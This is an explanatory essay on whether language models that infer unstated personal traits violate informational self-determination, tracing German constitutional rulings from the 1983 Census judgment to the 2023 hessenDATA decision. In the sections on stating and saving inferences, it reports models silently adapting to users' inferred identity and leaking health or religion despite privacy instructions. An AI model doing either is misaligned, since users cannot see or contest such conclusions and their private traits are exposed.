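# Whether Language Models That Infer Personal Traits Violate Informational Self-Determination

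## What is being asked, and how a trait can be inferred from text

Informational self-determination is the right to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of one's own personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first recognised the right in 1983, in a judgment on a national census. People who fill in a census form know which facts they have disclosed, but chatbot users may not know what a language model might infer from their words, such as an illness, religion or sexual orientation they never mentioned. An inferred trait is a personal characteristic that someone did not state and that another party draws from other information. Many of these traits count as sensitive data under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Whether inferring them breaches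 the user's right is disputed, and the disagreement is partly about law, partly about philosophy and partly about what the programs actually do.

A language model writes text one word at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. It develops its own strategies during training on large amounts of data (Anthropic, 2025), rather than following rules written by hand. To predict human writing well, it needs to know a good deal about people's lives, including which medicines go with which diseases and what tired people write to their managers. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a language model trained further to answer requests. Between taking in words and producing them, the model works on long lists of numbers called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Those numbers can reflect a trait that does not appear in any of the words.

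### Three questions in three weeks

In a hypothetical case, a woman asks an assistant whether grapefruit is a problem with her tablets. A week later she wants help moving a standing Thursday appointment. In the third week she asks how to explain to her manager that she is tired all the time. She never names an illness, and plenty of healthy people make each of these requests. Grapefruit interferes with some common medicines for cholesterol and blood pressure, the appointment may be a piano lesson, and most tired people are short of sleep.

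*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case, in which a woman named Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. A model given suitable instructions can infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health.

European regulators sort personal data by how the controller (the person or body that decides why and how to process the data) comes to have them. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) distinguish provided data, which a person actively hands over, from observed data, which she supplies by using a service or device, and inferred data, which the controller creates from either. The woman's three questions are provided data, the fact that she usually writes late on Wednesday nights would be observed data, and "probably has this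 illness" would be inferred data. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), issued by the Board's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, class inferred data as "new" personal data because the person did not provide them. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of how assistants handle information about disability, calls an inferred attribute "a disclosure the sender never made".

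### How weak clues add up

None of the three questions shows that the woman is ill, but together they can come close. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the arithmetic. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's users have a certain illness, and that each question is ten times likelier to come from someone with the illness than from someone without it. In its simplest form the rule works on odds:

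odds after a clue = odds before it × (how often the ill give the clue ÷ how often everyone else does)

The odds start at 2 to 98. One clue turns them into 20 to 98, a probability of 17%. Two clues make 200 to 98, or 67%, and three make 2,000 to 98, or 95%. Head counts show the same thing. Take 100,000 users, and let half of the ill and 5% of the others ask each question:

| Questions asked | Ill users who asked them all | Other users who asked them all | Share who are ill |
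|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| one | 1,000 | 4,900 | 17% |
| two | 500 | 245 | 67% |
| three | 250 | 12 | 95% |

The woman supplied only the clues. The 2% and the factor of ten come from general knowledge about illness and people. Monteiro and colleagues make the same point in information-theoretic terms: the input alone carries little information about the trait, but outside knowledge and population patterns make the trait recoverable. This complicates a right to control one's data, because the woman did withhold the sensitive fact and has no control over what is generally known about grapefruit.

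The figures depend on the assumptions behind them. If each question were three times as likely among the ill instead of ten times, three of them would give 36%. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the clues are independent within each group, so that a healthy user who asks one question is no more likely to ask another. In practice, this is often false. An older man with high blood pressure and a weekly physiotherapy session may well ask all three. If healthy users who have asked one question go on to ask the next 25% of the time instead of 5%, while nothing changes among the ill, each further clue only doubles the odds, and three clues give 45%. If all three questions had a single cause, the second and third would add nothing and the probability would stay at 17%. The simple calculation can also give too low a probability, when a combination of clues is much rarer among healthy people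 than the individual clues suggest.

Nobody has built this formula into a language model. It describes what the evidence supports, and a model may draw a different conclusion. Models do seem to rely on population patterns. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested whether models pick up preferences that users only hint at. Leading models were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype and 33.0% when it went against one. They also confused users with other people. Their accuracy was 42.1% on the user's own preferences and 17.5% when they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's. If the woman had asked about her father's tablets, an assistant might have inferred that she had his illness.

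Models do not seem to simply add clues up either. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote matched conversations that differed only in small demographic cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or a slang phrase, and asked five models for film recommendations. When two kinds of cue occurred together, the recommendations shifted 28 to 38% less than the sum of the separate shifts. The study measured changes in film titles, not probabilities, so it neither confirms nor refutes a Bayesian account, but it is a reason not to assume that any given assistant has inferred the 95% figure.

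### Forming, saying, saving, passing on

An inferred trait can go through four stages. The model infers it while answering, and may then state it in the answer or save it to memory, the notes about a user that an assistant keeps for later conversations. Someone may also pass the trait on or use it for another purpose. Monteiro and colleagues similarly distinguish between inferences that a system generates, retains and transmits.

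Forming an inference is the hardest stage to observe, but there is now some direct evidence of it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a patient who was thirty weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver values. Asked which one further symptom to check, the model answered visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description never used the word "preeclampsia", but activation patterns that normally go with it were present. When the researchers suppressed them, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. The model's answer therefore depended partly on a diagnosis that the description had not named. However, this was a textbook case in a prompt that called for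 a diagnosis, and the researchers report that their method gives them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Whether a model also forms a picture of the person it is talking to is a separate question. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three small models multiple-choice questions about the user after each of about 58,000 texts, most of them real conversations or adversarial prompts. They compressed the answers into a short list of numbers, altered that list and wrote it back into the model. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of its answers about the altered trait, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. Changing the intent that a model ascribed to the user also changed whether it refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same. The experiment captures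 the model's estimate of the user, which may be wrong.

Much of the earlier evidence is weaker. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a trait from the activations, and take its success as proof that the model represents the trait. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four well-known probe studies, including one on user demographics, and compared the probes with predictions made from the input text alone. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others, so a probe's success may reflect only the wording of the input. This objection is weaker against Holmov and colleagues, who changed the activations and found that the answers changed too. Reading a particular conclusion from the activations is still unreliable. Anthropic's method for translating activations into sentences sometimes produces details that were never in the conversation,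 so a user who suspects that an assistant has inferred something about her health cannot simply check its activations.

The conclusion can still affect her. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which compares ChatGPT's answers by inferred political orientation, defines implicit personalization as a model deducing a user's background from nuances in the prompts and adapting its answers. The assistant may give the woman a useful warning about her medicine, but it may also steer her away from a demanding job without giving a reason. Yan and colleagues stress that users can neither see nor contest this adaptation.

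Stating the inference can embarrass her, especially if someone is reading over her shoulder, but it also lets her object. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* recommends showing the inference and letting the person confirm, correct or discard it. Models seem more often to say nothing. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work in which leading models changed their behaviour according to the user's inferred identity and rarely mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that even the written reasoning some models produce before an answer can leave out a cue about someone's beliefs that the model has adopted, though the paper does not treat the omission as deliberate concealment.

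Saving notes lets an assistant keep its conclusion after the conversation ends and combine clues from different conversations. An assistant that started afresh each week would hold one clue at a time and never get past 17%. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 28% of the ChatGPT memories it studied contained personal data as defined by the GDPR.

A model can reveal a trait without naming it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026) gave five current models the stored notes of fictional users, some of which pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble, and asked them to answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. A second model then read only the reply and guessed the trait. With an instruction to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the trait, yet it was among the second model's three best guesses in 25.2% of cases. Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named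 it less than 1% of the time but still gave it away in about 16% of cases. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted how often the second model guessed the trait when the notes contained no sign of it. They counted a case as a leak if any one of five replies gave the trait away, so a single reply would leak less often.

In a typical case, a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies revealed that the writer had diabetes. Asking whether the room had a refrigerator would have met the same need without revealing this.

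The other form of this stage is reuse, such as when a provider draws a conclusion to answer a health question and then uses it to sell advertising. This falls directly under purpose limitation, the rule that data gathered for one purpose may not be freely used for another. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, warned in a 2018 opinion that repurposing data from profiles is likely to affect informational self-determination.

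### Who learns what about whom

So far the woman has been the assistant's user. She chose to write to it, she wants something from it, and the company that runs it may be the only party able to learn anything about her.

Her manager could instead paste her emails into an assistant and ask whether she is hiding an illness. She may never have used an assistant herself, and the manager who learns the answer has power over her. In its survey of privacy incidents, *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) treats inference mainly in this form, where the victim is a bystander and a malicious user learns the trait by using the model as an "inference engine". Its scheme has no separate entry for an assistant that infers something about its own user and tells nobody.

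A company or public authority might also run a model over text it already holds, such as an insurer's years of customer letters or a welfare office's case files. The people concerned have not asked for help and may never hear of it. On the figures in the table, searching 100,000 people for those who gave all three clues would produce a list of about 262 people, 12 of whom do not have the illness.

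### Interference, justification and violation

Lawyers distinguish interfering with a right from violating it. An interference is any act that touches a protected right and therefore needs a justification, and a violation is an interference that lacks a sufficient one. Police who search a flat within the terms of a judge's valid warrant interfere with the resident's right to her home but do not violate it. To be justified, an interference must, among other things, be proportionate, meaning it must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable and necessary for it, and not be excessive in relation to it.

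Even a benign inference can be hard to justify on these terms. Suppose the assistant infers the woman's illness so that it can warn her about grapefruit. The aim is legitimate and the inference may help her, but it may not be necessary, since the assistant could ask which tablets she takes. If the company then sells the inference to advertisers, it needs a new justification, because her wish for an answer about grapefruit does not cover that use.

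Much of the disagreement over inference comes from running together two steps, interference and justification. One side points out that the woman lost control of something she had kept to herself, which is an argument for interference. The other replies that the inference was useful and did her no harm, which is an argument about justification. Both can be right, and European regulators in effect hold both views. *Guidelines 8/2020* warn that inferring characteristics a person has not disclosed undermines her control over her data, while the Article 29 Working Party accepts profiling if the controller has a lawful basis and respects the data protection principles. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018) want controllers to show in advance that "high risk inferences" are reasonable, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation and are hard to verify.

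Inferring personal traits could violate the right always, never, or only in some cases. Defending the first answer means showing that every conclusion about an unstated trait is an interference and that no justification is ever good enough. The second can rest on either of two grounds. There may be no interference, because the model infers nothing about the woman that a well-read pharmacist could not have worked out, or there may be an interference that the service she asked for always justifies. On the third answer, it depends on the stage and the purpose. The same conclusion about the same woman could be lawful while it shapes a warning about her tablets and unlawful once it reaches her manager. Anyone who takes this view still has to say where between those two points the conclusion becomes unlawful.

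## The 1983 Census judgment and what the right protects

In 1982 the Bundestag, West Germany's parliament, unanimously passed an act for a national census in 1983. Enumerators would count the whole population using questionnaires, and anyone who refused to answer faced a fine. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), which lawyers call the Census judgment, sets out the main provisions. Residents had to give their name, address, sex, date of birth, marital status, nationality and membership of any religious community. They also had to state their main source of income, qualifications, employer, working hours and commuting time. Tenants had to report their rent. The government argued that the 1970 census was out of date and that population figures were needed to set, among other things, constituency boundaries and each state's number of votes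 in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states.

The Act also let the authorities pass the answers on. Municipalities could compare them with the civil register (the official list of residents) and correct it. Statistical offices could send individual records without names to ministries and other bodies, and to municipalities for local planning. Researchers could receive records without names or addresses.

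A boycott movement formed under slogans such as "Meine Daten gehören mir" (my data belong to me). In *Zensus, Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz*, the legal scholar Marion Albers (2024) ranks it among the largest protest movements in the history of the Federal Republic and reports more than a thousand constitutional complaints. The Court decided six of them, brought by 30 people. It attributed part of the alarm to misconceptions about the census, but accepted that only experts could fully grasp what modern data processing made possible.

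The complainants won in part. The Court upheld the questions it reviewed, on condition that the legislature added safeguards, such as written information about residents' rights, early deletion of names and addresses, and a ban on enumerators working close to their own homes. It allowed the transfers to researchers but struck down the comparison with the civil register and the transfers to ministries and municipalities. The data protection blogger poklaszlo (2023) recounts in *The birth of informational self-determination* that the census went ahead only in 1987, with new guarantees.

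Much of the argument against the register comparison concerned purpose. Statistics and administration need different rules, and the Act combined the two. Registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so a resident who filled in the form could not foresee who would use the answers or why. The Act forbade the authorities to use the information against the person who had supplied it, but the Court found this insufficient. It also doubted that leaving names out of the records sent to ministries protected anyone, because officials could easily work out whom a record described. An inferred illness raises a similar difficulty. The woman who asked about grapefruit left out the diagnosis, but a reader may still be able to infer it.

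### From stored records to changed behaviour

The complainants had also relied on two older rights. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the inviolability of the home protects people from officials entering or bugging their homes, but not from questions about their rent. It also held that freedom of expression did not apply, because census answers are statements of fact, not opinions. The Court therefore turned to the general right of personality, which it had derived in earlier cases from the two articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, that protect the free development of personality and human dignity. Neither article mentions data, so the Court had to explain why they should cover it.

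The court began its argument with computers, which now let authorities keep details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds from anywhere, and combine them with data from other collections into a partial or nearly complete personality profile. The person described would have too little control over whether the profile was accurate and how others used it.

The Court next argued that people who cannot tell with sufficient certainty what others know about them may find it hard to make plans and decisions freely. Those who fear that someone will record and keep evidence of unconventional behaviour will, in the Court's words, "try not to draw attention to themselves". It gave the example of a citizen who expects the authorities to register everyone at a demonstration and decides to stay at home. The citizen has given up a constitutional freedom even though nobody has collected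 or misused any data.

The Court reasoned that this harms citizens, who lose opportunities for personal development, and also harms free democratic society, which relies on its citizens to take part. It concluded that the right of personality must protect people against the unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of their data, and that individuals may in principle decide for themselves about the disclosure and use of their data.

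The Court's claim about behaviour is a psychological prediction, and the Court cited no study for it. Surveys and experiments could test whether users of assistants hold back. If users do not, the argument is much weaker, though the worry about inaccurate profiles remains.

The judgment's reasoning fits inferred traits better than its age would suggest, because it depends on what others know and hardly at all on how they learned it. The woman remembers what she typed, but she cannot tell what anyone has concluded from it. The reasoning fits less well on the question of who holds the knowledge, because the Court had in mind authorities with files and the power to act on them. When a language model's activations reflect a probable illness for a fraction of a second and no person or database ever receives that information, it is unclear whether anybody knows anything about her.

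### Why no data can count as insignificant

The Court held that when the state demands data, one must consider how the authorities could use it and for what purposes, as well as what kind of information it is. Because computers can link records, a fact that seems trivial on its own may gain new relevance. Under automatic processing, "it can therefore no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant".

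For inference, this is perhaps the most useful sentence in the judgment. The woman's standing Thursday appointment revealed almost nothing on its own, but it strengthened the case that she was ill. The Court refused to sort data into harmless and sensitive items, a method that would have treated each of her three questions as harmless. It held that whether data are sensitive depends on the context of use, not solely on whether they concern intimate matters. Article 9 GDPR, by contrast, starts from a list of subjects such as health and religion.

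The sentence does not make all data equally serious. The Federal Constitutional Court applied it to the census and concluded that the answers by themselves could not yield personality profiles. The court would have judged differently if officials had been able to link the answers to sensitive records elsewhere, or if the state had introduced a uniform personal identifier that made such linking easy. Barriers between collections therefore counted in the census's favour, and an assistant's memory removes one such barrier.

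In 1983, linking data mostly meant combining two written records. A language model can infer a trait that no record contains by adding what it has learned about people in general. The judges did not discuss this case, but their reasoning still applies to it, because processing gives the woman's question about her tablets its new relevance whether the missing information comes from another file or from general medical knowledge.

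### What "no absolute control" means

The Court immediately limited the right it had announced, saying that it gives nobody absolute or unlimited control over "their" data (the quotation marks are the Court's). It reasoned that people develop their personality within a community and depend on communicating with others, and that personal information "mirrors social reality and thus cannot be attributed exclusively to the person concerned".

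The woman's illness, if she has one, also concerns her doctor, her partner and the colleague who covers her shifts. The inference depends even less on her alone, and someone defending the assistant could argue that she never had a right to control a conclusion drawn largely from general knowledge.

Albers (2026), in *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law*, holds that the passage makes restrictions on the right easier to justify without narrowing the right itself. If the passage did narrow the right, some conclusions about a person would fall outside it and need no justification. The text supports Albers's reading, because the Court concluded from the passage that individuals must accept restrictions serving overriding public interests, and a right can be restricted only where it applies. On this reading, the assistant's provider can use the social character of information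 to help justify an inference, but must still justify it.

### When a restriction is lawful

The Federal Constitutional Court held that a restriction of the right must be proportionate, serve an overriding public interest, and rest on a statute that makes clear to citizens what it permits. The legislature must also provide organisational and procedural safeguards against misuse.

The Court found that the duty to answer the census questions interfered with the right, without asking whether any resident had suffered harm. It then found the interference justified, given the additional safeguards, because the state needed reliable figures for planning and had no less intrusive way to get them. Voluntary sample surveys were still too prone to error, and drawing the data from existing registers would have required officials to link records on individuals, which was no less intrusive. The legislature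 had to keep the full count under review, since better statistical methods could one day make it disproportionate. Whether an interference is necessary therefore depends on the alternatives available at the time. An inference that an assistant needs today to give a useful warning may become unnecessary once a model can give the same warning without it.

The Court set stricter rules for data about identifiable individuals than for statistics. If the state compels people to provide data that stay attached to their names, the legislature must specify precisely what the data are for, and the authorities may not stockpile them for purposes not yet decided. These requirements brought strict purpose limitation into German constitutional law. People are also entitled to information about the processing and to deletion, and independent data protection officers must be involved.

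Nobody can list in advance all the tasks that census figures will serve. The Court accepted this and required other protections instead, including strict confidentiality and anonymisation as early as possible. It also told the legislature to consider whether a question could stigmatise people, for instance by marking them as drug addicts or mentally ill.

The Court allowed the state to gather statistical facts under safeguards. Such facts could include that 2% of users have an illness, and that people who have it ask certain questions more often. A model that uses these facts to conclude that a particular woman is probably ill applies them to an identifiable person, and the Court's stricter rules apply to that step. Those rules primarily bind the state, and how far they reach a private company is a separate question.

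### Where the idea came from

The Court had earlier protected a private sphere, which it saw as closed to outsiders. This sphere included a doctor's files and secretly taped conversations. In its 1969 Microcensus decision, about a smaller official survey, the Court had also warned against registering and cataloguing a person's whole personality, even in anonymous statistics.

Albers explains that critics found the image of a sphere unhelpful. Whether something is private depends on who would know it, since a patient may want her doctor to know about an illness but not her manager. The critics also thought that where data came from mattered less than what others could learn from it and do with it.

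In its Eppler decision of 1980, the Court moved away from the idea of a private sphere. Erhard Eppler, a Social Democratic politician, objected that others had attributed to him a public remark that he had not made in that form. A public remark on a public matter is hardly private, so the Court relied instead on the general right of personality and held that people may in principle decide how to present themselves to others. An assistant that wrongly concludes that a user is ill similarly attributes something false to a person. The parallel is limited, however, because the Court later made clear that nobody has a right to be seen only as they see themselves.

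The name of the new right came from an expert report that Wilhelm Steinmüller and colleagues wrote for the Interior Ministry in 1971. They described a right to decide what information about oneself to give to whom, and in what circumstances. The American scholar Alan Westin had defined privacy similarly. According to Albers, the Court's main addition was to extend the right to cover how data are used, as well as whether they are given out.

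Without that addition, the right would offer little protection against inferred traits. The woman chose to disclose her question about the tablets, so a right over disclosure alone would have stopped protecting her once she sent it. She needs a right over use to object to what someone later concludes from it.

### Control over data or early protection against harm

Scholars disagree about what kind of right this is. The control reading takes the Court's formula literally and treats the right as a power to decide, so a person who loses that power has a complaint even if no other harm follows. Albers points out that, on this reading, every step in the processing of personal data is in principle an interference that needs consent or a valid legal basis.

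Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*, compares this structure to ownership. An owner can object to anyone who uses her property without permission, and need not show damage. Likewise, recording a licence plate, storing it and combining it with location data are three separate interferences. Poscher claims only that the Court's rules work as if data were property, not that the Court regards data as property.

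The control reading helps people in practice because it requires those who process their data to justify it first. People rarely find out what others do with their data and would struggle to prove harm. Johannes Masing defends a broad right partly for this reason. Albers replies that a right cannot be defined merely by how useful it is for making others give reasons.

Her deeper objection is that people create information by interpreting data in a particular context, with knowledge of their own, whereas the control reading treats data as an object that stays the same when it is passed on. This objection is especially strong for inferred traits. The other party produced the conclusion "probably ill", which the woman never held or passed to anyone, so it is odd to describe this as taking something from her.

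Poscher objects that the control reading loses sight of what is at stake. When he was vice dean of a law faculty, the university's alumni network refused to give him the addresses of the faculty's own graduates because they had not consented in writing. On the control reading the refusal was correct, although he saw no danger to anyone in the transfer. He adds that the approach fails for AI systems because nobody can say which data a self-learning system has processed, how often, or in what combinations, so nobody could count the interferences, let alone justify each one.

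On Poscher's alternative, the risk reading, there is no free-standing right to data protection. The rights that matter are privacy, liberty, equality and freedom of assembly, and data protection makes them take effect earlier. Courts would normally turn away someone who complains only that the police might one day break up her meeting. With personal data, the law already responds to that kind of abstract danger. For example, it generally forbids the state to collect citizens' religious or political convictions because someone could misuse the list, without requiring proof that misuse is imminent. In Poscher's account, processing data "as such does no harm." He credits Gabriele Britz, a constitutional lawyer, with first describing the German right as an "accessory" to others, and also cites Karl-Heinz Ladeur, who asks in the title of a 2009 article whether the right is a legal misconstruction.

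If abstract danger is the test, some dangers will be too small to matter. Poscher compares them to a healthy tree in a city park, which could fall on someone in a storm but which nobody can force the city to cut down. He argues that digital life has similar ordinary risks. His doctor's practice once asked him to sign a form so that assistants could call out his name in the waiting room. Calling out names carried some risk, since an employer might hear that a patient had been seen at a cancer specialist's, but people had always accepted it.

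The Census judgment supports both readings. Its reasons favour the risk reading, because the Court argued from deterrence and used the example of a demonstration, which is really about freedom of assembly. Its formula favours the control reading, and so does the Court's finding that the census questions interfered with the right, which it reached without first identifying a danger to anyone in particular.

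Albers accepts neither reading as it stands. She considers a purely instrumental account misleading because people have interests in how others handle information about them that other rights do not cover. They may want to know or influence what others have concluded about them, or to make sure that an authority has the correct facts. She proposes that legislation first regulate how data and knowledge about people arise, and that specific rights such as freedom of expression then apply in the particular contexts where they are relevant.

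### An inference that nobody uses

The readings differ most clearly over an inference that has no effect. Suppose that the assistant, while answering the question about grapefruit, infers that the woman is probably ill. It gives her the same answer it would have given anyone and retains nothing afterward.

On the control reading, this is an interference if working out a trait counts as a use of her data. She asked about a fruit and did not agree to an assessment of her health. The lack of consequences matters in weighing the justification and makes a violation less likely, but it does not remove the interference. The step that interferes is hard to identify because the model has to process her words to answer at all, and it may reach the conclusion in the same computation. In that case, nobody can point to a separate act for which she could have refused consent.

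Under the risk reading, the answer depends on the danger the system creates, and a conclusion that disappears without anyone reading it probably poses no more danger than everyday digital life. A pharmacist who hears the same question may form the same suspicion and soon forget it. The answer could change if the system made such conclusions easy to extract, or if users came to believe that it assessed their health and stopped asking medical questions. The deterrence that worried the Court in 1983 can occur even if no one uses the data, because people need only fear that someone will.

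If the assistant saves the conclusion to memory, the control and risk readings differ much less, even if nobody ever opens the note. On the control reading, storage is a further interference. On the risk reading, an employer, an insurer or a hacker could misuse a stored note that a named user is probably ill, and legal protection need not depend on actual misuse. The dispute between the two readings therefore matters mainly when a conclusion is never used and leaves no record. The judges in 1983 did not have to decide that case, because the census answers were going to be recorded.

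## German rulings on analysing data the state already holds

In the census case, the judges had to decide which answers the state could demand and who could see them. In later cases, the police already held the data, usually lawfully, and the dispute was about what they could infer from them. The answer developed over four rulings between 2006 and 2020, and the Federal Constitutional Court stated it in full in *Automated data analysis* (2023), its judgment on police software in the states of Hesse and Hamburg.

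### Profiling, number plates and the counter-terrorism database

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in North Rhine-Westphalia searched for undiscovered terrorists by electronic profiling, comparing large sets of records to find people who fit a list of traits. Universities, registration offices and the Central Register of Foreigners handed over data on millions of people. The police looked for men aged 18 to 40 who were or had been students, were Muslim and came from certain countries. None of these traits is suspicious in itself, but the police treated people who had all of them as worth investigating. A Moroccan student complained, and in April 2006 the Court ruled in his favour. It held that the police may use this method only if facts point to a concrete danger to something as important as life or the security of the state, and that a general fear of attacks was not enough.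 The judges gave weight to the number of people who had done nothing to prompt the search, and to the risk that it would stigmatise Muslims.

The Court has changed its view on whether a search interferes with the rights of the people it clears. Police cameras that read number plates compare each plate with a list of wanted vehicles, and nearly all comparisons produce no match. In March 2008, ruling on laws in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, the Court found no interference in such cases, provided that the system compared the plate at once and deleted it without a trace. In December 2018, ruling on a Bavarian law, it held that the check interferes with the rights of every driver, because police who set up such a checkpoint want to check them all and cannot find the wanted cars without doing so. The interference is less severe when there is no match, because the comparison takes seconds and has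 no consequences for the driver.

A number-plate check shows only whether a plate is on a list, so it produces no other new knowledge about the driver. The counter-terrorism database shared by German police and intelligence services raised a harder problem, because Parliament had allowed the authorities to mine it for connections between people, places and events. In November 2020 the Court struck down the part of this power that covered prosecuting past offences. It upheld the part on preventing terrorist attacks, but read it narrowly, so that the authorities must already be able to identify a danger. The Court reasoned that linking records over several steps can create suspicions that none of the records contained.

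### How hessenDATA worked

In 2017 Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. In 2018 the state parliament passed a law to cover the practice. Hamburg adopted a nearly identical law in 2019 but had not used it by the time of the judgment. Hesse's government argued that police records were scattered across separate systems and that valuable warnings went unnoticed. It pointed to the murders committed by the neo-Nazi group NSU, during which authorities had shared information poorly.

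The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings test cases on fundamental rights, organised complaints against both laws. The complainants in Hesse included a lawyer and a retired teacher whom the domestic intelligence service had watched since her youth, according to GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*. In Hamburg, a defence lawyer, an activist and several journalists complained, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*.

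At the hearing in December 2022, the Hessian interior ministry reported that 2,099 people had access to hessenDATA and that the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 2,000 of these cases the police were trying to avert a danger, and in the other 12,000 they were trying to prevent offences before any specific danger had arisen.

The platform drew automatically on three police databases. One of them, the case management system, holds reports on matters such as traffic accidents, including the names of witnesses and people who have filed complaints. The police also used phone connection records and the contents of seized phones, and could add data from social networks if a court ordered it. A single request for the phones that had been near a radio mast returned about 100,000 pieces of data. The judges asked how officers made sure that an entry in the case management system was relevant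 to the crime they hoped to prevent. The ministry answered that relevance could never be ruled out, and that nobody who appeared in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense. According to GFF, a shared address or football club could be enough for the software to link a bystander to someone else.

### Why purpose limitation was not enough

The Federal Constitutional Court held that automated analysis interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose data go into it. The court reasoned that the police use the data beyond the occasion for which they collected them, and that the analysis can generate new knowledge that affects a person's rights.

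Purpose limitation applies to the first ground. The authority that collected the data may use them as a lead in the same task, to protect the same interests. For a new purpose, the Court asks whether the state could constitutionally collect the data again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. Police who tapped a phone to stop a kidnapping could not use the recording to pursue a shoplifter, because they may not tap a phone to investigate shoplifting.

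This test considers how the police obtained each item, not what the items reveal in combination. Collecting a witness statement about a traffic accident is easy to justify, so under this test reusing it is too. The Court explained that purpose limitation dates from a time when people linked the data themselves, so their working hours limited what they could find out. Software for automated analysis is meant to remove that limit. The judges accepted this as a legitimate aim but held that it exposes people to profiles that no officer could have compiled by hand. The software can also fill gaps in what the police know about a person with "algorithmic assumptions" about the people and events around them.

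Purpose limitation works only if officers can tell where each item of data came from, but witnesses at the hearing agreed that the police were not labelling their data. The Court did not decide whether Hesse had broken the rule, because the complainants had not argued the point in enough detail.

The Court allowed automated analysis under conditions that depend on how severe the interference is. An expert statement to the Bundestag describes this approach as a tiered model.

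| How severe the analysis is | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious, for instance because it allows precise profiles of behaviour or relationships | An identifiable danger to an especially weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or an especially weighty interest with weaker signs of danger |
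| No deeper insight than officers could realistically have gained by hand, only more slowly | Purpose limitation may be enough |

A danger is identifiable when specific facts show what kind of incident may occur within a foreseeable time and which people are likely to be involved. General experience of crime is not enough.

Both laws failed this test. They allowed the police to analyse unlimited data by any method in "justified individual cases" to prevent serious offences, even without an identifiable danger. The Court declared Hamburg's provision void. It let Hesse's remain in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under conditions that included a written explanation for each use and a ban on data from phone tapping. The Court had not reviewed the power to analyse data to avert a danger, so that power remained in force. According to the ministry's figures, about six in seven uses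 of hessenDATA had been based on the provision the Court found unconstitutional.

The states had also argued that the technology could not do everything the laws permitted and that they did not intend to use it to its full legal extent. The Court replied that the severity of the interference depends on what the law allows. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that it did not want self-learning software, but the judges saw no significant difference between the two terms.

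### What makes an analysis more or less severe

Much of the judgment consists of factors that legislators can adjust to make an analysis less intrusive.

| Factor | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Kind and amount of data | Few sources, only suspects and their close contacts, files added by hand | Unlimited sources, including records on witnesses and victims |
| Openness of the search | A search term tied to known facts | A search for statistical peculiarities with no person or event in mind |
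| Kind of result | Matches, or a list of dangerous places | Machine evaluations of named people |
| Error | Ways to find and correct mistakes | Error-prone methods and links that nobody can retrace |
| Discrimination | Checks on how data are selected and how good they are | Results that can disadvantage people for reasons such as origin or belief |
| Self-learning systems | The law rules them out | Software refines or creates its own profiles of suspicious people |
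| Secrecy and consequences | Narrow limits on using the results | Covert use, and further investigation of people who did nothing to prompt it |

None of the cases involved a language model, but the factors are general enough to apply to one. Suppose a police authority runs a model over messages from seized phones and posts from social networks to estimate each writer's political views. One of the phones belongs to a man suspected of theft and contains messages from a friend, a teacher, who complains about her landlord, jokes about a minister and asks who is coming to a demonstration on Saturday.

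The teacher's messages are private, and she gave the police no reason to look at them. A legislature could make the interference less severe by excluding seized phones or anyone who is not a suspect. Even then, the model would add its general knowledge of how people with different politics write. The Court partly anticipated this, noting that software can combine personal with non-personal data, and rely on mere correlations, to produce insights that would not otherwise be visible. Such analysis goes beyond the linking of records that the Court considered in 1983.

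**Openness.** Officers who suspect a man of planning an arson attack could ask whether his messages mention the building. The officers in the example, by contrast, have no event or suspect in mind and sort everyone by outlook. The Court held that the police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds or the law narrowly restricts the method. A language model makes such searches easy, since an officer can type any question, whether or not the facts of a case support it.

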